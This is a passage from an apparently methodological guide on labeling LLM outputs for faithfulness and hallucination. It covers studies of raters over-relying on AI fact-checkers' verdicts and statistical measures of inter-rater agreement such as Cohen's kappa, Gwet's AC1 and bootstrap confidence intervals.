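| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning were the most accurate when the checker was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotes improved less when the checker was right, but its mistakes didn't make them less accurate. Search results without selected quotes made little difference (68.7%), which suggests that the benefit came from the checker's choice of quotes. Showing raters the two opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, but accuracy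 was only 64.9%, possibly because they had so much to read.

If the rates in the table held for other sentences, raters would be more accurate when shown the verdict than when shown only quotes, once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. But there would then be little reason to involve a rater. With a checker that was right 90% of the time, raters who saw its verdict would be right about 82% of the time, so using the checker's label directly would be more accurate. This is only a rough guide, because easier sentences would raise the raters' accuracy as well as the checker's.

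The evidence that wrong verdicts mislead raters is stronger than the evidence that quotes help them. Raters were less accurate when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning (p < 0.001). Quotes improved accuracy overall (p = 0.023), but this was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Even with this bonus, raters who saw the checker's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse on the items the checker got wrong than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

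### Why showing the evidence as well may not be enough

An earlier experiment suggests that showing raters a verdict is risky even when they also have the evidence to check it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia. They split the workers into five groups of 16, with different kinds of help.

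| Help | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation together with the passages did worse than those who saw only the passages, though the groups were small. They also took slightly longer. People who saw only the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who saw only the passages, but they made many more errors when ChatGPT was wrong. In the DeepMind experiments, every kind of help slowed raters down.

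People may also read less evidence when an explanation seems to summarize it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Of those who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of those who received the two types of explanation. However, all three groups followed the AI's wrong verdicts at similar rates (32% to 39%), so the reduced reading did no clear harm in this experiment. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, so the study didn't test how well people would have done without it.

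### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotes, and took a majority vote. On the 280 hard sentences, this vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combined with the checker's verdicts on the rest, it brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided raters.

But the quotes may not be the only reason for the improvement. This round was open to people who had taken part before, so many of the raters may have had more practice than the earlier unaided group.

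A later wave of experiments makes this explanation more likely. The researchers again recruited from the same pool, averaging 471 people per experiment. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time without help, almost matching the 75.1% that individuals had achieved with quotes in the round that produced the 91.3% figure.

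Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. When people handled the 280 hard sentences and the checker handled the rest, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotes. Showing raters the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the rest of the output made no significant difference.

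Raters who have learned to find good evidence may gain little from an assistant that finds it for them, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. The results across waves don't prove that individual raters improved, since some of the weaker ones may have stopped taking part. Either way, a test of an assistant with new raters may not predict how it will affect an experienced team.

The checker is also an old model by now. A better one would make fewer mistakes, so there would be fewer sentences where people could improve its answers.

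### Does this apply to faithfulness?

The DeepMind raters judged factuality, so any reliable web page could count as evidence. If this checker were given the clause about Michael Collins from the Apollo summary, it would easily find pages confirming that he stayed in orbit. Those pages would help someone judging factuality, but they could lead a faithfulness rater to pass a claim that the passage doesn't support. An AI that helps raters judge faithfulness should therefore take its evidence only from the source.

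Selected quotes may help less in that case. Raters already have the source, and quoting from it is much like highlighting it. Highlighting didn't improve accuracy in Krishna and colleagues' test. When a claim is missing from the source, the assistant can at most show the closest passages, and the rater has to notice that none of them mentions Collins. Over-reliance seems more likely to carry over, because raters can accept a wrong verdict without checking the evidence, whether it is a web page or a supplied document.

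*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on faithfulness. Trained raters decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. For 22 topics they worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. For another 14 topics they saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics differed, so the suggested labels may not have caused all of the increase.

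A closer match with GPT-4o could be an improvement if its labels were often right. An independent person who labeled a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original rater about a third of the time. The original raters had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as failing to check the end of a sentence. Seeing its label may have helped raters on some items and misled them on others, and we can't tell from the rate of agreement which happened more often.

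### The case for showing a verdict

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) gave raters much more help in *UniSumEval*, and their results are the best argument for it. They needed faithfulness labels for 8,133 sentences from summaries of texts in nine fields, some more than 10,000 words long. For each sentence, three crowdworkers agreed or disagreed with an AI's verdict, which came with a one-sentence reason. They also saw the source, with the most relevant 30% of its sentences highlighted.

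The researchers replaced 20% of the tasks with checks whose answers they already knew, to catch raters who accepted everything. Some checks paired an obviously unsupported sentence with a verdict that it was correct, so raters had to disagree with the verdict to pass.

In a smaller comparison, chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.28 with highlights alone, 0.55 with the AI's verdict added, and 0.63 with its reason as well. Raters rejected 19.3% of the errors the AI had flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had passed. Both percentages count individual answers, three for each sentence.

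This protocol made it possible to label long texts in detail without experts. But the comparison measured agreement, not accuracy. All three raters saw the same verdict, so their agreement would have risen even if they had followed it without thinking. The 2.6% is also hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean that the AI missed few errors or that raters failed to notice the ones it missed.

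The attention checks give only limited reassurance because the planted sentences came from elsewhere and were easy to reject. A harder check would pair a subtle error with a verdict that wrongly calls it correct.

### When suggested labels become the test

Over-reliance causes a further problem when researchers use assisted labels to measure how good the AI is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied this with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. Raters read excerpts from community conversations, such as people in New York discussing COVID vaccines, and chose which themes applied. Some saw a language model's suggested themes first. This task is subjective, so raters may be easier to influence than when checking dates against a passage.

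GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Raters on the New York excerpts took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with it. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the difference. They felt more confident in their answers, but did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The raters' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without help and by 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19. Anyone using the assisted labels would have formed a different impression of what motivated the speakers.

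GPT-4 also appeared to improve. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced, even though its answers were the same in both cases.

A simple calculation shows why such labels can't fairly test the model that influenced them. Suppose an LLM judge gives yes-or-no answers and is right on a share $a$ of the items. Raters confirm all its correct answers, but also accept a share $r$ of its mistakes. If researchers treat the raters' labels as correct, the judge's measured accuracy will be:

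$$a + r(1-a)$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time and raters accept half of its mistakes, it would score 90% against their labels. A perfect judge would also score 90%, because it would disagree with the labels wherever the raters had accepted a mistake.

Testing a different model from the one that assisted the raters reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than with people's labels. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unaided raters. Labels influenced by GPT-4 would therefore probably favor Llama as well.

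### Choosing how to use an assistant

Researchers who need labels to test an LLM judge should collect them without AI help. If they also want the most accurate labels, they can ask raters to judge each item first and then show them the AI's advice. For example, a rater might accept the Apollo summary's claim that the landing came two days after the launch, then change their answer when the AI quotes the passage, which gives four days. The researchers can use the first answer to measure how often raters and the judge agree, and the second as the corrected label.

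Jain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that making people decide before they see advice can reduce over-reliance on it, but didn't test this themselves. Deciding first takes longer, and raters who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

The two rounds can also involve different people. Subbiah and colleagues, for example, had a separate group of raters consider errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers had to remove the false alarms themselves, which would be a lot of work on a large dataset.

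If raters will answer only once, it is safer to show them evidence without a verdict. Showing evidence seems most useful for new raters and for long sources. The assistant should include passages that might contradict a claim as well as ones that might support it, because a one-sided selection of quotes can influence raters much like a verdict. Raters should still be able to search the full source.

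Dividing items between people and an AI makes the most sense when there are too many for people to judge. The AI's confidence score must be lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Researchers should choose the confidence cutoff on one set of items and measure accuracy on another. They should also have people judge a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident, without seeing its answers. Otherwise, researchers won't find mistakes like the about 125 that the DeepMind method left in place.

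## How is agreement between raters calculated?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters labeled the same way. Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims against their sources, without seeing each other's answers:

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| A: not supported | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

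Raters A and B both passed 78 of the 100 claims and both failed 8, so their raw agreement is 86%. But two raters who pass most claims will often agree even if neither has read the sources. If A passed a random 80% of claims and B a random 90%, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%.

A chance-corrected coefficient measures how much better than this the raters did. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then:

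$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.46$$

The raters agreed on 86% of items, and chance alone would produce 74% agreement. They therefore achieved 12 of the 26 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a result of 12/26, or about 0.46. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative result means less agreement than chance would produce.

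### What counts as chance

The 0.46 above is Cohen's kappa, which works for two raters. Other coefficients share the same basic formula but define expected agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. If $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bk}$ are the shares of items to which A and B gave label $k$, then:

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Fleiss' kappa handles several raters, as long as every item has the same number of labels. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters pass a claim, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the claim scores 1/3. In general, if $n$ raters judge item $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the item's agreement is:

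$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

The average of these values is $p_o$. Fleiss' kappa calculates $p_e$ by pooling everyone's labels. If $\bar p_k$ is the share of all labels that are $k$, then $p_e = \sum_k \bar p_k^2$. The calculation uses only the counts of each label, so different people can judge different items, which suits crowdsourcing.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

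$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole pool, regardless of item. With unordered labels, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. The calculation allows missing answers because it uses whatever pairs each item has. Items with only one label have no pairs, so they are excluded.

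When two raters give unordered labels and none are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's kappa, because alpha and Fleiss' kappa both pool the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. The difference between those two is usually small unless one rater is much stricter than the other.

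Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 that rests on another idea of chance. A rater who knows the right label doesn't agree with anyone by luck, so chance agreement requires at least one rater to guess. Nobody can see which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates how common they were from the label frequencies. With two labels, if raters passed a share $\bar p$ of the items, the estimate is $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This equals 1 when they passed half the items and approaches 0 when they passed nearly all of them. Gwet assumes that a guess produces agreement half the time, so expected agreement is half the estimate. For $q$ labels, the formula becomes:

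$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$$

Applied to the 100 claims, the four coefficients give these results:

| Coefficient | Raters | Basis for expected agreement | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater's own label frequencies | 0.740 | 0.46 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Pooled label frequencies | 0.745 | 0.45 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Pooled frequencies, with a small-sample correction | 0.744 | 0.45 |
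| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Estimated share of guesses | 0.255 | 0.81 |

The first three hardly differ. AC1 is far higher, even though the raters' answers are the same.

### When one label is much more common

The gap comes from unequal label frequencies, which are normal in this field because most constraints are met and most claims have support. In MCJudgeBench, the constraint-following benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 555 of the 653 reference labels are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". If two raters used the labels in those proportions, the agreement expected under kappa would be:

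$$p_e = 0.850^2 + 0.100^2 + 0.051^2 \approx 0.735$$

Suppose they agreed on 90% of the constraints. The table shows what that would be worth with these label frequencies and with equally common labels:

| Coefficient | MCJudgeBench's label frequencies | Three equally common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

As one label becomes more common, kappa falls and AC1 rises slightly, although the raters disagree equally often.

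A high kappa is easier to get when the labels are balanced. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, two raters had 90.3% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The two labels were fairly evenly split, so expected agreement was only about 0.50.

Three of Lee and colleagues' raters labeled the same 10% of the instructions, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.877. If that subset had the same label frequencies as the whole benchmark, pairs of raters must have agreed on about 97% of the constraints, which is higher than the 90% in the calculation.

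Kappa is also very sensitive to a few answers when some labels are much more common than others. The three pairs of raters had Cohen's kappas of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93, but this spread is weak evidence that one pair was less consistent. A tenth of the benchmark is only about 65 constraints, and on the same assumption about label frequencies, the best pair disagreed on roughly one constraint and the worst on roughly three.

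### Which figure is right?

Gwet argues that kappa is misleading when one label dominates. In one example, two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Their raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, which is the same as Fleiss' kappa for two raters, is −0.03. A negative value means the raters agree less than expected by chance, which seems absurd here. Gwet's AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

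Gwet also simulated raters whose true reliability was known, with the trait present in 95% of cases. In some simulations, each rater guessed on 5% of cases. In others, one guessed on 20% and the other on 5%. The raters were always right when they didn't guess. On average, kappa was 32% to 60% below the true value, while AC1 was at most about 2% below it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the same problem, recommends AC1 when one of two labels accounts for more than 60% of cases. But for a given raw agreement, kappa falls gradually as the labels become less balanced. When one label accounts for 60% of cases, a raw agreement of 90% still gives a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.80 when the labels are evenly split.

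The simulation favors AC1 partly because both make the same assumptions. The simulated raters were right whenever they weren't guessing, and their guesses were evenly split between the two labels. Real raters who stop paying attention may instead keep choosing the label that is usually right, such as "yes" on a checklist where 85% of the answers are "yes".

Suppose two raters each pass a random 90% of claims without looking at any source. They agree 82% of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, because their labels contain no information about the claims, but their AC1 is 0.78. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) makes the general objection that AC1 can be positive or negative when two raters' answers are unrelated, whereas kappa is always 0.

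The absurd result in Gwet's example also looks more reasonable if the raters' job was to find the rare cases without the trait. Together they gave seven "no" labels, but they never both gave one to the same case. A researcher looking for hallucinations in mostly faithful summaries would have learned almost nothing from these raters about which summaries contained them.

The choice between kappa and AC1 depends partly on what the labels are for. Kappa is more informative about whether raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, while AC1 stays closer to how often they give the same answer. However, if a sample contains very few bad outputs, raters have little opportunity to show that they can recognize them, so a low kappa may reflect an unsuitable sample rather than poor raters.

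Calculating agreement separately for each label shows which label the raters agree on less. In the table of 100 claims, the raters gave 30 "not supported" labels between them, and 16 of those matched (two for each of the eight claims that both failed), so agreement on that label is 53%. For "supported", 156 of 170 labels matched, or 92%. Neither 0.46 nor 0.81 shows this difference.

Many researchers report several measures of agreement instead of choosing a single coefficient. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for faithfulness labels. One practical reason for reporting several is that kappa is undefined if both raters give every item the same label, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses language models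 as the raters and reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, since almost all the labels in some of its settings are "no".

### Scales, spans and rankings

All the calculations so far treat every disagreement as equally serious. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would make a 4 and a 5 as different as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a scale of $k$ points, scores $i$ and $j$ earn a credit of:

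$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|i-j|}{k-1}$$

Weighted agreement gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Linear weights divide the distance between the ratings by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 get a credit of 0.75, and a 1 and a 5 get none. Quadratic weights square the fraction before subtracting it, so a 4 and a 5 get about 0.94. On a scale of "yes", "partial" and "no", linear weights give half credit when one rater chooses "yes" and the other chooses "partial". Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

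Krippendorff's alpha can do this too if researchers replace the 0 or 1 for each pair with a distance. With squared differences, a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and a 1 and a 5 as a disagreement of 16. Researchers need to name the distance they used because it can change the result greatly. Zhang and colleagues, who recruited summary raters on Mechanical Turk, suspected that a 10-point scale had contributed to a low alpha of about 0.40. This is plausible if they treated a 7 and an 8 as completely different, but less so if they used squared differences.

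When researchers plan to average scores, they can report the standard deviation between raters, as Krishna and colleagues did for long summaries. If three raters give a summary 70, 80 and 90, the standard deviation is 10 points, which is easy to compare with the difference between two models' scores. However, the standard deviation isn't corrected for chance, and it will be small if all the raters score almost every summary between 85 and 90.

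The intraclass correlation coefficient estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items. James explains that some versions describe a single rater's scores, while others describe the average of several raters' scores. If the coefficient is 0.50 for a single rater, it will be about 0.83 for the average of five equally reliable raters, so researchers have to state which version they report.

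When raters rank outputs, a rank correlation measures how similar their rankings are. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that two raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose one rater ranks four summaries A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. They agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Correlations don't measure whether raters gave the same scores. If one rater gives three summaries 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is perfect. But the raters disagree about every summary, and if the passing score is 3, the first rater passes all three summaries and the second passes only one.

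Marked spans need a measure of overlap. A common method is to treat one rater's spans as the reference and calculate the other's F1 score. It makes no difference which rater serves as the reference. For the raters who highlighted "two" and "two days later" in the Apollo summary, 3 characters match out of the 3 and 14 they marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{3 + 14} = 0.35$$

Intersection over union for the same spans was 0.21. F1 is higher than intersection over union unless the spans overlap perfectly or not at all, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly. F1 can also be calculated by counting only exact matches, in which case these raters would score 0. James describes another measure, gamma, that aligns the raters' spans before correcting for chance, but it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

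### How precise is the figure?

A coefficient calculated from 100 claims only estimates the agreement the same raters would reach on many more. If each claim in the first table came from a different summary, the 95% confidence interval for Cohen's kappa would run from about 0.23 to 0.69. A p-value can be used to test whether kappa is above zero, meaning that agreement is better than chance, but it does not measure how much better.

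Answers are usually related, and ignoring this makes an interval too narrow. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* deals with this by resampling questions, in a method called the bootstrap. The 300 answers that both raters labeled came from 100 questions, three for each. The usual procedure would be:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
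2. Include all three answers to every question drawn, and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The researchers' interval was 0.729 to 0.879. Keeping the three answers together matters because a vague question might cause the raters to disagree about all of them. Resampling single answers would treat that one question as three independent pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where the three answers always produced the same result, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as wide as the one from resampling single answers.

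The same reasoning applies to constraints from one output, or claims from one summary. If several summaries share a source, resampling the sources is safer, since a confusing source can make raters disagree about all of its summaries.

Intervals also discourage people from reading too much into small differences. The study's kappa was 0.69 (interval 0.54 to 0.82) for questions designed to trigger common misconceptions and 0.83 (0.64 to 0.97) for questions that require combining several facts. The intervals overlap, and about 100 answers in each group were too few to establish which kind of question was harder to label consistently.

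Very small samples may not show that raters agree more often than they would by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' recruitment study, workers scored four summaries per task. After five tasks, the confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.18 to 0.44. It excluded zero only after eight tasks, when it ran from 0.06 to 0.44.

Researchers who use a variance formula instead of resampling should check that it suits their purpose. Joseph Fleiss published one for Fleiss' kappa that assumes no agreement beyond chance. It can help test whether kappa is zero, but *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that it is invalid for confidence intervals and criticizes its systematic misuse. Widely used software, including SPSS, had included the formula.

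Resampling items doesn't account for the choice of raters either. The interval from 0.729 to 0.879 describes how much kappa might change with other questions and the same two raters. Kappa for a different pair of raters might fall well outside it.

### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often translate kappa into words. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

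| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss one medical example. Two neurologists had sorted patients into four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same category for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans. Landis and Koch did not test whether labels with a kappa of 0.61 were good enough for any particular use.

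The bands have nevertheless become informal pass marks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still says that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable and values above 0.8 show strong agreement. Such rules are convenient for reviewers and make it harder for researchers to dismiss a low figure. But the agreement value for the same raters can easily move from one band to another even when they work just as carefully.

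Label frequencies alone can change how kappa rates the same raw agreement. With 90% raw agreement, kappa would be "almost perfect" if MCJudgeBench's three labels were equally common, but barely "substantial" with their real frequencies. Kappa also depends on the choice of categories. If we count "certain" and "probable" multiple sclerosis as the same diagnosis, the neurologists' kappa for the Winnipeg patients rises from 0.21 to 0.33.

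Switching coefficients can also change which band a result falls into. For the 100 claims in the first table, Cohen's kappa is "moderate" and AC1 is "almost perfect". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a real case in which two raters diagnosing personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). A researcher who switched to AC1 and kept the old bands could therefore make mediocre agreement look excellent. Vach and Gerke advise against applying the bands to AC1 at all, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

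Even for a single coefficient, the confidence interval may cover more than one band of agreement. The interval of 0.729 to 0.879 in the hallucination study includes both "substantial" and "almost perfect", and the interval for the 100 claims runs from "fair" to "substantial".

James cites a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with benchmarks based on replication. Researchers would repeat the labeling with another group of raters to judge what level of agreement is realistic for the task. This takes more work than applying a universal cutoff, but it compares raters on the same items with the same label frequencies. A similar comparison within a pilot could show whether a new guideline had helped. If agreement on the same claims rose from 0.46 to 0.60 with new raters, the increase would be more useful to know than the fact that both figures count as "moderate".

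### What to report

A paper should give raw agreement, at least one chance-corrected coefficient with its exact name, the frequency of each label, and a confidence interval with the unit that the researchers resampled to compute it. It should also say whether they calculated agreement before or after adjudication, the process of settling disagreements. If the two raters in the first table discussed their 14 disagreements and resolved 12 of them, raw agreement would rise from 86% to 98%. The higher figure would reflect their discussion rather than how consistently they had applied the guideline on their own.

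*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* states that neither rater's labels were corrected before the calculation. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) also calculated agreement before adjudication for *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, and F1 was 0.88 for the characters marked as wrong. But the second group of raters reviewed records that already contained an expert's labels, so they probably agreed more often than if they had labeled the records from scratch.

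For the 100 claims, two sentences would be enough:

> Two raters separately judged 100 claims, each from a different summary, and agreed on 86 before any discussion (Cohen's kappa 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69). Rater A marked 20 claims as unsupported, rater B marked 10, and both marked 8.

The second sentence lets readers rebuild the whole table and then calculate AC1 or how often the raters agreed about unsupported claims.

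## What does disagreement mean, and how is the final label set?

The two raters in the last example disagreed about 14 of their 100 claims, but a benchmark usually needs one label for each claim. Researchers should first find out why the raters disagreed. A third person could break every tie, which would correct a careless mistake but wouldn't help much with a sentence that has two reasonable readings.

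### Four reasons raters disagree

**Slips.** In *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization*, Ito, Fang and colleagues (2023) had three people score summaries sentence by sentence, probably by hand in a spreadsheet. In several cases the number of scores didn't match the number of sentences. If a rater skips a row, every later score may end up beside the wrong sentence. The researchers asked the raters to correct their work, but a form that requires one answer per sentence would prevent the problem.

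**Unclear guidelines.** If a model gives a wrong date but adds that it isn't sure, one rater might call this a hallucination and another an honest mistake. In *Halluscoring 2026*, a contest for systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) classified a false claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but only as an error if the model expressed uncertainty. If such a question comes up halfway through a project, researchers need to write a rule and relabel the earlier items it affects.

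**Missing expertise.** One contest question asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "In the year 1945". The year is right, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the reference label is "hallucinated". A rater who checked only the year would pass the answer. The remedy is to give raters a verified answer or send the item to someone who knows the subject.

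When a text is ambiguous, two careful raters can disagree without either making a mistake. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks after Donald Trump's "comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which the article supports. It could also mean that Trump had commented on both, which the article doesn't support.

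As with checklists, asking both raters for their reasons often reveals which of these causes is at work.

### Should "ambiguous" be a label?

Koupaee and colleagues define a summary as ambiguous if it has several correct readings, given the source, that lead to different judgements of faithfulness. Professional linguists looked for such cases in 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts reviewed their answers and made the final decisions. This process identified 131 ambiguous sentences (17%). Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73 (Cohen's kappa).

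If so many sentences have no single right answer, scoring against a yes-or-no label penalizes a rater or LLM judge for choosing the other reasonable reading. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, the LLM judges' labels agreed more closely with the reference labels in every setup tested.

But some of their 16 types of ambiguity look more like gaps in a guideline. In one example, the source mentions a "converted trawler" and the summary calls it a "fishing boat". In another, parents rescue a boy from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". A rule about how much raters may infer could settle both cases. A rule could even settle the Merkel sentence, for instance if raters had to pass any sentence with at least one natural reading that the source supports. The labels would then be consistent, but readers could still be misled.

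An "ambiguous" label also makes it easy for raters to avoid difficult decisions. Researchers can discourage this by asking anyone who chooses the label to write out both readings. A rater who can think of only one probably needs to look at the source more closely.

### Why reported agreement varies so much

Published values range from barely moderate to almost perfect, even among studies with trained raters:

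| Study | What raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues, first dataset | Whether an answer is a hallucination, given the verified answer | Cohen's kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Alansari and colleagues, second dataset | The same question | Cohen's kappa 0.92 |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Whether a sentence is ambiguous | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
| Ito and colleagues | How informative, concise and fluent a sentence is | Average Cohen's kappa 0.48 |
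| Chen and colleagues | Whether an article supports an answer | Fleiss' kappa 0.46 |

The first and last rows differ mostly because the raters had different tasks. In the contest's first dataset, two raters compared answers to 827 questions against verified answers and evidence. For TRIVIA+, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, raters had to find the evidence themselves in articles that averaged about 9,300 characters and could be as long as 94,000.

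Chen and colleagues also selected difficult items. They kept questions for which a large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, expecting more hallucinations among them. This probably made rating harder too, because a correct answer takes more thought to recognize when its wording differs from the reference. Alansari and colleagues describe a selection process for the contest that kept questions on which models consistently hallucinated. Those questions can still be easy to rate for someone who has the answer.

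Finer categories lower agreement further. In the contest's second dataset, kappa fell to 0.86 when raters had to name the broad type of hallucination and to 0.80 for the narrow type. The 0.46 for TRIVIA+ is therefore not evidence that its raters were less careful than the contest's.

### Raters can agree on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. If a "verified" answer is wrong, two raters who follow it will make the same mistake, and kappa will count this as agreement.

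Chen and colleagues measured their raters' accuracy after two rounds of training. Individual raters were right about 77% of the time. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so about one in nine of their shared answers was wrong. With two possible labels and independent mistakes, the expected figure would be:

$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 92\%$$

The raters had four labels. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the other three labels, two raters who agreed would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some sentences led different people to the same wrong answer.

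The same problem limits majority votes. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is:

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 90\%$$

In the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote with about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right only 80.6% of the time.

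A few very misleading sentences could explain the gap. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the sentences and 15% of the time on the misleading fifth. Their average accuracy is 75%. A majority vote of five raters would get about 99% of the ordinary sentences right and 3% of the misleading ones, for 80% overall. Adding more raters wouldn't help, because most would still choose the wrong answer for the misleading sentences.

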